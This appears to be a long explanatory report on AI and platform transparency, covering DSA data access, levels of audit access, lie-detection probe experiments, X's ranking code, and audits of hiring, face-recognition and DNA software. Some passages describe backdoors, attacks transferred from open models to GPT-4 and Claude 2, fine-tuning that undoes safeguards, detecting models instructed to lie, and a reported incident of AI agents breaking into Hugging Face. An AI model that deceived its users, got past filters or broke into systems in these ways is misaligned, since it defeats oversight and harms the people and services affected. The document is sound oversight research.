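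Researchers can get the data in several ways, each with a weakness. Companies can make agreements with selected researchers, but the companies then control the topics and can end the agreement. Companies can also build public interfaces for the purpose, such as searchable ad libraries. Researchers can also use interfaces meant for software developers, although YouTube's left out personalised recommendations. Scraping captures what users see, but websites can block it. Before the 2017 German election, a project called Datenspende ("data donation") recruited 4,500 volunteers to record what Google showed them when they searched for parties and candidates.

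Observability deals with two of the objections to inference. Observers with a legal right to continuing access do not depend on the company's tolerance, and they are more likely to notice when the system changes. But observability does not provide reasons for decisions, and a right of access is of little use to people who cannot afford to exercise it. Rieder and Hofmann present observability as a complement to regulation, not a substitute for it.

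Leerssen uses this distinction to sort the duties in the Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024. Some follow the older idea of explaining algorithms. Article 27, for example, requires platforms to describe in plain language the main parameters of the systems that recommend content. Leerssen doubts that a description simple enough for the general public can convey anything meaningful about how such a system works.

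Other duties fit observability better. Under Article 39, very large platforms must keep a public, searchable repository of advertisements, showing each one's content, who paid for it, whom it reached and the main parameters used to target it. Outsiders can use this to study questions the platform did not anticipate.

Statements of reasons also let users challenge decisions. Leerssen calls this "justificatory transparency", a term borrowed from the legal scholar Margot Kaminski. Such a statement may describe the software's workings badly and still be useful. If a platform says that it removed a photograph for nudity, and the photograph shows a fully dressed person, the user has good grounds for an appeal whatever the real cause was. Similarly, the refused 62-year-old could dispute a false claim about her debts if they were only 8,000. She would have much less to argue with if the lender had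 chosen a false reason that fitted her file.

### Researchers' access to platform data by late 2026

Article 40 of the Act gives researchers rights to data from very large platforms and search engines, those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers can ask a platform directly for publicly available data under Article 40(12), and those vetted by a national regulator can obtain non-public data under Article 40(4). These rights cover a growing number of services, though not an ordinary lender's software. According to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, the European Commission added Roblox, Reddit and ChatGPT to its list in August 2026, with ChatGPT classed as a search engine. The Commission can fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover for breaking the Act.

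*Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) records a talk that Katrin Weller of the research institute GESIS gave on 16 September 2026. By then, few researchers had succeeded in applying for data under Article 40 of the Act. Many applications had failed or were still under review, and regulators had not approved any request for non-public data.

The requirements help explain this. Applicants for non-public data must work at an academic institution and have no commercial interests. They may study only "systemic risks" to the EU, such as threats to elections or to children, and must show that they cannot get the data elsewhere. They also need a data management plan, a data protection assessment and strict security, and must apply separately for each platform. The regulator in the platform's home country, usually Ireland, makes the final decision, often after several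 rounds of questions. Researchers have to guess what data a platform holds, because the catalogues that platforms must provide are still superficial.

Public data is easier to request, but Weller reported that platforms disagree about what counts as public and do not always respond well to inquiries. A more basic problem, according to Annabell's *Regulating a floating signifier* (2026), is that neither the Act nor the detailed rules under it define "data", and companies take it to mean predefined sets of anonymous, aggregated numbers. Such totals would be enough to calculate an approval gap, but finding an incoherent pair requires individual cases.

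Some caution about sharing platform data with researchers is reasonable because, as Leerssen points out, political campaigns and intimate conversations appear on the same platforms, often with no clear technical boundary between them. Platforms have stressed how sensitive their data is and have questioned whether researchers can be trusted with it. But Bruns records that the same companies regularly sell such data, which weakens their argument. Privacy also does little to justify making researchers apply separately to every platform.

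Leerssen thinks the category of systemic risks is broad enough to allow most research, but worries that limiting research to it ties independent scholars to the regulator's agenda, when exploratory work may prove useful to regulators only years later. For now, Weller recommends combining requests under the Act with scraping, donated data and developer interfaces, which researchers were already using before the Act.

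## What access beyond outputs adds

Researchers apply for platform data under the Digital Services Act because what users see on their screens doesn't answer many of their questions. An auditor of the lender's software may likewise want more than its decisions, such as the score behind a refusal, the model itself, or the email in which somebody decided that postcodes should count. Providers often resist handing these over, so she needs to know which of them would help answer her question.

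### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four main kinds of access. The table applies them to the lender.

| Access | What the auditor can see or do |
| --- | --- |
| Black-box | Submit any form and see "approved" or "refused" |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal information, such as a score of 0.49 where approval takes 0.50 |
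| White-box | Also inspect all the weights and activations, and train the model further |
| Outside-the-box | Read documents, source code, training data, internal test results and records of how the lender uses the system |

Activations are the numbers that a neural network computes as it produces an answer. They differ from one applicant to the next, while the network's weights stay the same. The network computes activations in layers, and each layer uses the results of the one before.

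The first three levels build on each other. Outside-the-box access is separate, since an auditor could read every memo the lender wrote about its software without being able to submit a form. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors can run any analysis on the provider's computers but cannot copy the model.

### The case for looking inside

Casper and colleagues think that a rigorous audit needs both white-box and outside-the-box access. One reason is that auditors can try only a few of the possible inputs and have to guess which ones matter. A thousand random queries would probably miss the bug that makes the system refuse applicants with 40 years in the same job, and would be just as likely to miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave.

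An auditor with only black-box access also cannot see which part of a system produced an answer. If a chatbot does not explain how to make a poison when asked, the model may lack the information, or a filter may be blocking its reply. In the second case, someone who gets around the filter could obtain the instructions. An auditor who finds a fault from outputs alone learns little about how to repair it. Developers can retrain the model on the examples that went wrong, but this may not fix the underlying cause.

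With white-box access, meaning access to a system's internals, an auditor can search for failures more efficiently. She can calculate gradients, which show how much the output would change if she changed each part of the input slightly, and use them to move towards a failure instead of trying inputs blindly. Attackers used this method to find some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, two leading language models of 2023. They did not need either model's internals, because they developed the attacks on open models, whose weights anyone can download, and the same inputs then worked on the closed ones. Outsiders who lack white-box access to a system can therefore sometimes use another model's internals instead.

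White-box access also allows fine-tuning, or training the model further on new examples. Developers fine-tune models to suppress harmful abilities, but Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid such safeguards. An auditor can likewise fine-tune a model to bring out abilities that ordinary queries miss.

The most ambitious claim for access to a system's internals is that it can provide evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor suspects that a chatbot changes its answers to please conservative or liberal users. She can query it for examples, but finding none proves little. With white-box access, she can train a classifier to guess a user's politics from the chatbot's activations. If no classifier can do this, the chatbot is probably not adjusting its answers to the user's politics, because it does not carry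 that information. The reasoning is sound, but a classifier can also fail because it is too simple or has too few examples to learn from. If it succeeds, the auditor still does not know whether the chatbot uses the information. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect.

Documents and data can show who labelled the training examples, what problems the developer found in its own tests, and why it chose one design over another. An applicant who asks why her postcode counts wants the lender's reasons, which are more likely to be in its records than in the model's weights.

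### The case for starting with queries

Cen and Alur, who regard black-box access as the necessary minimum, compare it with what an auditor could learn from a provider's training data, its training procedure or the model's "skeleton", meaning its design without the learned weights. A developer can build many different models from the same data, procedure and skeleton. If the lender trained its software twice on the same loans, from different random starting weights, the two versions could treat some applicants differently. An auditor with only the loan records could not tell which version the lender uses, but if she queries the software, she can attribute the answers to that particular version.

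Access to the training procedure can still be revealing. Around 2017, Facebook's ranking algorithm began giving an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". In 2019, the company's data scientists found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to include misinformation. The public learned of the problem from a whistleblower in 2021. Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier audit of the procedure might have made the company justify the weighting or drop it.

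Attribution is a good argument against judging a system by its training data alone, but not against white-box access, because the weights belong to the same model that answers the queries. Cen and Alur's other reasons for preferring queries are practical. Queries expose fewer trade secrets and less private data, they take fewer resources, and one standard test can work for many systems, even after a provider redesigns its model. These advantages do not show that an auditor learns as much without the weights.

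Casper and colleagues think that providers could limit the risk of leaks when they give auditors access to a system's internals. Auditors could work on the provider's premises, as more than 300 International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear facilities, and have confidentiality duties like those of financial auditors. Remote access is harder to secure because some combinations of internal information would let an auditor reconstruct the model's weights. They acknowledge that designing an interface that is both safe and flexible enough is still an open research problem.

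Cen and Alur concede that queries reveal nothing about developers' intentions or practices, and Casper and colleagues do not claim that fuller access guarantees a good audit, but they disagree about how much access auditors should get by default. Cen and Alur would start with queries and add whatever access a particular question requires. Casper and colleagues fear that if black-box audits become customary, regulators will find it hard to get anything better. They add that a weak audit can do harm by leading people to trust a system that nobody has properly examined. Industry has lobbied for the narrower standard. In 2021 Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code.

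The two papers also concern different kinds of audits. Cen and Alur's main example is New York City's hiring law, which requires selection rates that an auditor can estimate from queries. Casper and colleagues draw much of their evidence from image classifiers and language models, where auditors look for rare failures that nobody has described in advance. Their argument for deeper access is strong for those audits, but it gives little reason for a regulator to demand a model's weights to measure a gap in approval rates.

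### Measuring the value of access

Goyal and colleagues, who include Cen, tested this question experimentally. They trained a small neural network, the probe, to act as the auditor on tasks whose right answers they already knew. They varied how much access the probe had to the model's internals, how many queries it could make and the number of parameters in the probe. Parameters are a network's adjustable numbers, and here they stand for the auditor's computing power. The researchers ran each combination 64 times with different random choices. They then drew contour lines through the combinations that performed equally well to look for trade-offs, such as how many extra queries make up for not seeing inside the model.

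The first task was to estimate an approval gap. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small neural networks on invented data with five inputs, adjusting the training so that some networks had large gaps and others small ones. The probe received between 4 and 100 of a network's answers. Adding access to the network's internals reduced the average error by only 1 to 3 percentage points. More queries reduced the error by 4 to 10 points, at least for probes with 10,000 parameters or more, and a larger probe reduced it by 2 to 10 points.

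In the second task, a dishonest provider received one query but returned the model's answer to another. The substitute was the closest case to the original among those that were similarly clear-cut but got the opposite decision. Goyal and colleagues trained another 1,500 small networks for this task and measured success by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen swapped answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

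When the probe saw only yes-or-no decisions, AUROC stayed near chance, at about 0.50, regardless of the number of queries or the size of the probe. This is unsurprising because "refused" is a possible answer to almost any application, and the probe did not know the network's rule. Averaged over all query counts and probe sizes, AUROC rose by 0.08 when the probe could see the network's score and by another 0.06 when it could also see the layer nearest the output. The middle layer added almost nothing. The layer nearest the input added 0.05, presumably because it retains more detail about the case the network actually processed.

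Auditors can still catch some swaps from decisions alone. Canaries work on yes-or-no answers because the auditor knows in advance what the answer should be, information the probe was not given. The experiment also made swaps easier to catch in one respect, because the provider handed over the genuine internals of the substituted case. A provider more determined to cheat could invent internals to fit the original query. Goyal and colleagues expect this to be harder than changing a decision, but they did not test it.

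The third task used four real language models, made by Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba, with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Each model had judged whether statements were true or false, sometimes under instructions to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been instructed to deceive and misjudged a statement that it otherwise judged correctly. The probe saw the question and the reply, but not the instructions. The internal layer nearest the output raised AUROC by 0.13 on average, while each layer further in added 0.01 or less. The table gives average AUROC for different amounts of access and data.

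| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No internal layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One internal layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

On average, seeing one layer helped slightly more than having 2,900 extra transcripts. Full access added 0.21 for Mistral's model but only 0.08 for Google's, because the probe could already recognise most of the Google model's lies from the text.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lie that were absent from their training data. With every layer and 3,000 transcripts, average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one of the new settings, a model under pressure from a potentially harmful request chose a different answer from the one it would normally give. The probes for Meta's and Mistral's models did no better than chance in that setting, at 0.49 and 0.47. More transcripts usually made the results on new kinds of lie slightly worse, and more access sometimes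 did too. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had partly learned to detect the instruction to deceive, which may leave traces in the activations but may be absent when a model lies for another reason.

How much access an auditor needs therefore depends on her question. A regulator who enforces a limit on the approval gap would do better to ask for more queries than for access to the model's internals. An auditor who doubts that the answers are genuine should ask for scores and internals or prepare canaries. If she uses a lie detector, she should find out what kinds of lies its makers trained it on, because more access to the model does not make up for gaps in that training.

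The exact numbers are unlikely to hold for a real lender. The networks in the first two tasks were tiny and their data artificial, and the probes learned from more than a thousand similar networks for which the researchers already knew the correct answers. A regulator usually has only one lender to examine and no such collection to learn from. The third task used full-sized language models, but only one set of benchmark conversations. A better method might also reveal more from the same access.

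The experiments also gave the probes access only to activations, not to the weights, gradients, fine-tuning or documents that make up most of what Casper and colleagues ask for. The small benefit of the deeper layers is therefore weak evidence against their argument.

### Data about individual people

Even the simple data needed to measure a disparity can be hard to get in usable form. *Access Denied* examines what happens when a provider reduces or disguises data before sharing it, often to protect people's privacy. For the simulations, the researchers trained models to predict reoffending, using records of 25,835 people who left prison on parole in Georgia, and public health insurance coverage, using records of 221,702 people on low incomes in New York State. They then compared the racial disparities in the full data with those an auditor would find in the reduced data.

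Totals for each group worked well, even with noise added. Under differential privacy, a provider adds random noise to its figures so that nobody can reliably tell whether a particular person is in the data. At the setting the study found adequate for a sample of 1,000, the noise changes a count by two people on average. If the lender had approved 310 of 500 men, it might report 308 or 312, changing the approval rate by only 0.4 percentage points.

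Total counts of a system's decisions can also be useful in court. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights investigated an algorithm that the Dutch tax authority used to detect fraud in childcare allowances. The institute had only counts of the algorithm's right and wrong decisions for each gender, but its analysis served in legal proceedings as evidence of indirect discrimination.

An auditor who has only totals cannot investigate new questions, such as whether a disparity comes from a single postcode. She needs individual records for that, and a provider can easily make those records unreliable, even by accident. If the provider leaves out an important input and she runs the records through the model herself, large disparities will look smaller than they are. She cannot tell that the input is missing unless she knows which inputs the model uses.

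Synthetic data, which consists of artificial records that imitate the statistical patterns of real ones, was worse still. Whenever the real data contained a disparity, the synthetic versions understated it, and one of the four methods tested made every model look fair. A lender that offered synthetic records to protect its customers could therefore hide its bias unintentionally.

### What X's published code leaves out

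In 2023 X, then called Twitter, published much of the code that selects posts for users' timelines, and it released a major update in 2025. Its owner, Elon Musk, had said that publication would let outsiders determine "with reasonable accuracy" what users would probably see. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined how much outsiders can learn from the code, which runs to about 615,000 lines. They traced each decision back from the finished timeline until they found its source or could follow it no further in the published files.

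They found 13 dead ends, where code that runs depends on something X did not publish. One of the most important concerns ranking. A model predicts the probability that a user will like a post, reply to it and so on. The code multiplies each probability p by a weight w and adds up the results:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

X published this step, but not the model that predicts the probabilities or the weights it uses in practice. All 30 weights in the published code are zero by default. With those values every post would score zero, so X must set the real weights elsewhere. An auditor can see that the system could reward replies, but not whether it rewards them more than likes.

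The updated code can also use labels from Grok, X's language model, to remove posts as spam or adult content. X did not publish the instructions it gives Grok or its definition of spam. Even with both, an auditor could not be certain of reproducing a past decision, because a language model may label the same post differently on a second run. The auditor would also need the labels that X stored.

Some of the published code is misleading because X no longer runs it. Bekavac and Mayer found 36 references to missing settings in this unused code, which an auditor could easily mistake for gaps in the working system. The code also treats paying users differently now. In 2023 it multiplied the scores of authors with a paid blue checkmark by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. In the 2025 version the checkmark is one of the ranking model's inputs, and nobody outside X can tell whether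 it raises or lowers a post's score, or by how much.

X's published code revealed one feature that a study of outputs would have missed. Grok can label a post's political leaning, and the system can record how many left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral posts it showed each user. In that code, the labels do not affect which posts people see, so they cannot be detected from users' timelines. The recording is off by default, and outsiders do not know whether X has switched it on.

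Bekavac and Mayer recommend combining analysis of code with studies of outputs. In one output study, Twitter's own researchers found that the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the left in six of seven countries. Code could help investigators work out whether such a skew starts when the system gathers posts or when it ranks them. But outsiders cannot confirm that X runs the code it published, and in January 2026 X released a rewritten system that Bekavac and Mayer did not analyse.

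Investigators need a system's settings and logs to find out what it did, and a provider can restrict access to these even after a serious incident. In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three outside investigators then spent six days at OpenAI's offices to produce METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to Goyal and colleagues, the investigators had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything that was not public. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, wrote that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted otherwise. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a thorough investigation would require running all the models involved, reading complete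 transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar incidents.

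## What accountability requires beyond transparency

The investigators at OpenAI learned far more than outsiders could have from the agents' outputs, but they had no right to go beyond the seven questions agreed in advance. Knowing about a system is different from being able to demand answers from the people behind it. Premise 3, that others can hold someone accountable once a system is transparent, leaves out this difference.

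### An actor, a forum and a right to ask

In Bovens's account of accountability, an actor has to explain itself to a forum, which can question and judge it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) points out that anyone applying this account has to settle who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. The lender might be accountable to a financial regulator for any approval gap above five points, or to each refused applicant for the truth of its refusal letter. The software and its outputs could be the same under either arrangement, or if the lender owed nobody an explanation.

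The obligation also has to be enforceable. Bad publicity can hurt a company, but a lender can usually refuse to talk to a journalist.

*Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (Loi and Spielkamp, 2021) divides accountability into three elements. Responsibility for actions and choices makes praise, blame or legal penalties appropriate. Answerability requires an actor able and willing to reveal its reasons, and another party entitled to request them. Sanctionability means the actor can suffer consequences. Loi and Spielkamp note that scholars agree less about this last element, and that it is too narrow unless "sanction" includes moral blame and lost customers as well as legal punishment.

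Suppose the consumer group somehow obtained a perfect record of the lender's outputs, containing every application and the genuine decision on each.

| Element | What the record supplies | What is still missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Responsibility | Proof that the lender's system made these decisions | Who made the choices that led to them |
| Ability and willingness to give reasons | Facts for checking any reasons the lender gives | The reasons themselves |
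| Entitlement to ask | Nothing | A law or contract that gives someone this right |
| Exposure to sanction | Evidence for a complaint or a news story | Someone with the power to penalise the lender |

Transparency is not sufficient for accountability. If the record shows that the lender refuses everyone over 60, however good their finances, the group can write and ask why. If the lender ignores the letter, more records will not help, because the group already has all of them. A regulator with the same records and a legal power to demand an explanation could set a deadline and fine the lender for missing it. The system is equally transparent to the group and the regulator, but only the regulator can make the lender answer.

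A defender of premise 3 could reply that the group can give its records to the regulator. This often works, and it is a good reason to collect outputs. But it works only if a regulator has suitable powers and decides to use them, and making the lender's software transparent doesn't guarantee either condition.

### Responsibility spread over many people

When a lender, a software firm and a credit bureau all contribute to refusing a loan, each can blame the others. This is the problem of "many hands", one of four barriers to accountability that Helen Nissenbaum identified in 1996. The other three are that developers dismiss errors as unavoidable bugs, that people blame the computer as if it were a moral agent, and that software companies own their products while disclaiming liability for them.

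A good record of outputs can weaken one of these excuses. If it shows that the same error continued for a year after applicants complained, the lender will find it hard to call the error unavoidable. The record is much less helpful for separating the three companies' contributions, because each refusal results from all of them.

Responsibility can also be spread within one organisation. Loi and Spielkamp imagine a personnel officer who uses software to rate job applicants. Her managers encourage her to use it for every vacancy, but give her little time and poor training, so she does not know that it is unsuitable for some jobs. If a rejected candidate asks for her reasons, she can truthfully say that the software seemed the fairest and most accurate method available. That answer does not explain the candidate's rating, and punishing her would not correct her managers' choices.

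Suppose that candidate has a right to an answer from the personnel department, but not from the managers or the software's developer. Loi and Spielkamp would call this answerability formal and not substantial, because the department has to reply but may not know anything useful.

A law can deal with part of this problem by specifying who must answer for a decision. Cooper and colleagues observe that the accountable party need not have directly caused the harm, and may instead be the one with enough money to pay for it or the best ability to explain it. A legislature could make the lender answer for every refusal and leave it to recover its losses from the software firm. Applicants would then know whom to pursue, but the lender still could not explain a model it did not build, unless its contract obliged the software firm to help. Accountability is therefore difficult but possible when many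 parties are involved, though someone has to assign responsibility, which cannot be done by observing more outputs.

### A critical audience

Kemper and Kolkman (2019) argue in *Transparent to whom?* that nobody can hold an algorithm to account without a critical audience, meaning people interested enough to examine it and able to understand what they find. Such an audience is as necessary for outputs as for code. Kemper and Kolkman mention the Red River flood in the United States, where officials misinterpreted a model's outputs and wrongly assumed that the dikes were high enough.

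Even an expert audience can miss a serious fault. *Transparency ≠ Accountability* (boyd, 2016), presented to a meeting at the European Parliament, gives the example of Heartbleed, a vulnerability that entered the OpenSSL security software in 2011. The software's source code was public, thousands of computer scientists worked with it regularly, and hundreds of thousands of web servers relied on it. Many businesses also had a strong incentive to keep it secure, but nobody identified the flaw until 2014.

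Heartbleed is better evidence against relying on published code than against relying on outputs. It resembles the lender's rare bug with applicants who have spent 40 years in one job, whereas a large approval gap is much easier to find once somebody has the records. Still, Heartbleed shows that many capable people can have access without any of them looking in the right place.

An audience also needs a standard for judging what it finds. boyd asks whether it is fairer to give everyone an equal opportunity or to combat existing inequality, and argues that accountability is unlikely while people cannot say what they want from a system. In the dispute over COMPAS, ProPublica and Northpointe used the same counts and reached opposite conclusions. A forum with an agreed standard could have ruled for one of them, though people might reasonably have criticised that standard.

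The critical audience can be narrower than the general public. Loi and Spielkamp distinguish direct public accountability, where an organisation is transparent to everyone, from indirect public accountability, where it is transparent to auditors. They think both can be genuine. Most people who are refused a loan lack the time and training to study the lending model, so one competent inspector with a duty to examine it may help them more than extensive documentation on the lender's website. But they then depend on the inspector and need some way to check whether she is doing her job.

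### Accountability for results

Transparency might be necessary for accountability even if it is not sufficient. Cooper and colleagues think it is necessary, because without it nobody can identify who is responsible for a harm or where the harm came from. boyd is less sure that accountability requires transparent algorithms.

Results alone are sometimes enough to hold someone accountable. A landlord has to repair a leaking roof whether or not the tenants know why it leaks. A regulator could fine any lender whose approval gap exceeded five points, while letting the lender keep its model secret and choose its own remedy. Instacart ended its price tests even though outsiders could not check how it assigned shoppers to prices. The results must be visible, though, because a regulator cannot enforce a limit on the approval gap without knowing what the gap is.

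A rule about results can have poor effects if nobody is allowed to ask how a company meets it. Suppose the lender approves 300 of 500 men (60%) and 260 of 500 women (52%), a gap of eight points where the limit is five. It could comply by refusing another 15 men, which would lower the men's approval rate to 57% without helping any women. A regulator who can ask how the lender narrowed the gap can object to this method, while one who sees only the two rates may take the smaller gap as progress.

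Accountability for results also does little for one person with a complaint, who needs to know the grounds for a decision to tell whether it was right. Glenn Rodríguez, for example, could not show how the mistake on his COMPAS form had affected his score.

A further objection applies to public bodies even when the results are good. Loi and Spielkamp imagine a company that supplies a government with software for important decisions about the public. The company's chief executive has the software follow principles that are ethically and economically sounder than the ones the government requested, and the officials do not understand the software well enough to notice. The public gets better decisions. If accountability matters only as a means to good results, people have little to complain about. But Loi and Spielkamp also consider the view that accountability is an essential part of democratic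 self-government. On that view, the citizens have lost something, because they live under rules that nobody they elected chose or could defend.

This objection is weaker against a private lender, because customers do not elect the lender. The government could answer most of the objection without publishing the software if officials understood the rules and could be questioned about them.

Sometimes accountability comes before transparency. A regulator with the power to question a lender can use that power to find out how the lender's opaque system works. She needs a reason to begin with that lender rather than another, and looking for suspicious patterns in outputs is an easy way to find one.

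### The case for publishing audits

Many people who accept that transparency is not enough still think that publishing what a system does often leads to improvements. *Auditing AI*, a short 2026 book from MIT Press, makes this case. *Opening AI's Black Box*, a Penn Engineering article about the work of the book's co-author Danaé Metaxa, says that an audit can determine whether a system works as designed, whether the design is flawed, and whether the system causes harms its creators did not anticipate.

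*Auditer l'IA* (Guillaud, 2026), a French review, describes a book that begins with the formulas that allocate donated kidneys. Doctors and patients have continued to check these formulas for disparities by age, sex, geography and ethnicity, and have changed them as medical knowledge developed. The book also discusses Sabre, a reservation system that American Airlines launched in the 1960s. Rival airlines noticed that many of their flights were unavailable for booking and demanded an audit. The system's builder had thought it normal to favour its own company's seats. American regulators eventually banned the biased system and required a common one with publicly known rules.

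These audits led to change, but the rival airlines had unusual advantages. They understood the business, were losing money and could appeal to a regulator with authority over the whole industry. Most people who are refused loans have none of these advantages.

In 2016, ProPublica accused Facebook's advertising system of allowing discriminatory targeting. The company settled with the Justice Department only in 2022, for about $115,000, though it also had to remove the feature and accept regular independent audits. Guillaud draws a less hopeful lesson from this case than others have. He concludes that audits are difficult and slow and cost offenders little, but that nobody has found anything better. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) argue more constructively that audits alone are unlikely to achieve accountability, and that outside auditors need institutions designed to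 make their work effective.

### Error rates before and after companies were named

Individual successes could be exceptions, so it helps to compare companies before and after an audit names them. *Actionable Auditing* (2019), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, did this for commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. In an earlier audit, *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini had tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++. The products were about 99% accurate for light-skinned men, according to WGBH News' *Addressing Gender and Racial Bias in Facial Recognition Technology* (2018), but made many more mistakes with darker-skinned women.

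Buolamwini told the companies the results, and within seven months all three had released new versions. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on the same photographs and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named. Biometric Update's *New facial biometric bias study from Buolamwini fans flames of controversy* gives the results for these two. The table shows error rates for darker-skinned women.

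| | First audit | August 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IBM | 35% | about 17% |
| Megvii (Face++) | 34.5% | about 4% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | about 3% or less |
| Amazon | not tested | 31% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

Error rates at the three companies named in the first audit fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which it did not name, had error rates close to those the three companies had before the audit. This suggests that the audit made a difference, since an industry-wide improvement should have lowered the rates at Amazon and Kairos too. However, the named companies were not chosen at random, as they would be in an experiment, and without earlier figures for Amazon and Kairos, one cannot tell how much those two had improved on their own.

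*Saving Face* (2020) is evidence against another possible explanation, that the companies adjusted their products to suit the test photographs. It tested the products on photographs of celebrities instead, and again found smaller disparities in gender classification among the companies that researchers had already audited. By then these included Amazon, which had also released an update after the results came out.

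The improvement was narrow, however. When *Saving Face* tested how well the same companies' software guessed people's ages, the error rates for the best and worst subgroups differed by about 29 percentage points for both Microsoft and Amazon. Both companies' software did worst on darker-skinned women. The study suggests that audits may give companies a reason to improve only on the task on which auditors have publicly tested them.

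These audits used only outputs, and no law required the companies to respond. They responded to the threat to their reputations because the finding was simple and embarrassing, and each company could fix the problem by updating its product. A company has less reason to respond if it can avoid publishing the embarrassing figure.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City tried to make such publicity compulsory. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias every year, post the results on their websites, and notify candidates. The idea was that applicants could avoid employers with unfair tools, which would encourage employers to use fairer ones and software vendors to make them.

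In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for the audits and notices of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. The students found 18 audits and 13 notices. Some of these employers had no vacancies in the city, but Consumer Reports' *New Research* gives similarly low figures for the 267 that did, with 14 audits (5%) and 12 notices (4%).

The students could not tell how many of the other employers had broken the law. The law applies only if an employer relies solely on the tool's score, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's, so the same software may need an audit at one employer and not at another. Each employer decides whether the law covers its tool, and outsiders cannot see how it weighs the scores. An employer with no audit on its website may have no such tool, may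 have decided that the law does not cover its tool, or may be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, so they may also have missed some posted audits.

Nearly all the published audits had impact ratios above 0.8. An impact ratio divides one group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. If a hiring tool selected 60% of men and 52% of women, the ratio for women would be 0.52/0.60, or 0.87. A rule of thumb in American employment law is that a ratio below 0.8 calls for further investigation. The high ratios may mean that most tools treat groups fairly evenly, but employers also had a good reason to withhold low ones. The maximum penalty for failing to post an audit is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case based on a published audit could cost much more.

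Local Law 144 is a poor test of whether transparency produces accountability, because it produced so little transparency. The employers that did publish are a better test. The law sets no minimum ratio and does not require an employer to correct or explain a disparity. An employer could post a ratio of 0.5 every year and comply in full, although it might face liability under other laws. An applicant cannot sue under the law. She can complain to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, but Wright and colleagues knew of no one who had done so when their paper was published.

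In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reviewed the department's first two years of enforcement and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's telephone hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department had also checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits.

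This last comparison supports Kemper and Kolkman's argument, because the two groups of officials had the same public documents. The department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, which include routing complaints properly and, where appropriate, interviewing employers and having them demonstrate their tools. In an interview, the department could ask how much weight an employer gives to a score, which a table of selection rates does not show.

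### Compliant audits of DNA software

Even a more demanding forum can learn little from an audit based on a vague standard. American forensic laboratories use probabilistic genotyping software to analyse DNA samples that may contain material from several people. The software calculates a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the DNA evidence if the suspect contributed to the sample, divided by its probability if only other people did. STRmix, one of the two leading products, had been used in over 690,000 criminal cases worldwide by March 2025.

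A laboratory has to test such software on its own samples before using it in casework. These tests are supposed to establish an operational range, meaning the kinds of sample for which the laboratory has shown that its results are acceptable. The range might cover mixtures from up to three people that contain at least a certain amount of DNA. A defendant can argue that a sample fell outside the range, and some courts have excluded results for that reason.

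Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, examined five public reports of these tests against ASB 018, a 2020 American standard for them. They judged that all five could be read as complying with the standard's requirements, but found that the reports fell short of its stated aims at every stage, from the choice of what to test to how the laboratory communicated its findings.

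The standard's developers wanted laboratories to test the whole process, including the people in it. This matters because an analyst has to estimate how many people contributed to a sample before the software is run, and this estimate can greatly affect the result. The five reports mostly covered the software's performance alone. Laboratories were also supposed to limit the software's use according to the failures they observed, but the reports avoided describing errors as failures and set no such limits. They also left out details that an outsider would need to verify their claims. Jin and colleagues blame the standard's undefined terms and its requirements merely to "address" or "consider" a subject, which a laboratory can meet with little or no testing.

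A weak audit can leave a defendant worse off than no audit. If no limit is stated, her lawyer cannot argue that the sample exceeded one, but the prosecution can still tell the judge that the laboratory complied with a recognised standard. At least one federal court has counted compliance in favour of admitting such evidence.

Five reports cannot show how common these weaknesses are among the many laboratories that use the software, and another reader might judge compliance more strictly. But the study shows that the standard's wording allows poor audits. Jin and colleagues recommend that standards specify minimum tests and who must carry them out, and that people outside the laboratories help write the standards.

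### Public registers and the people they describe

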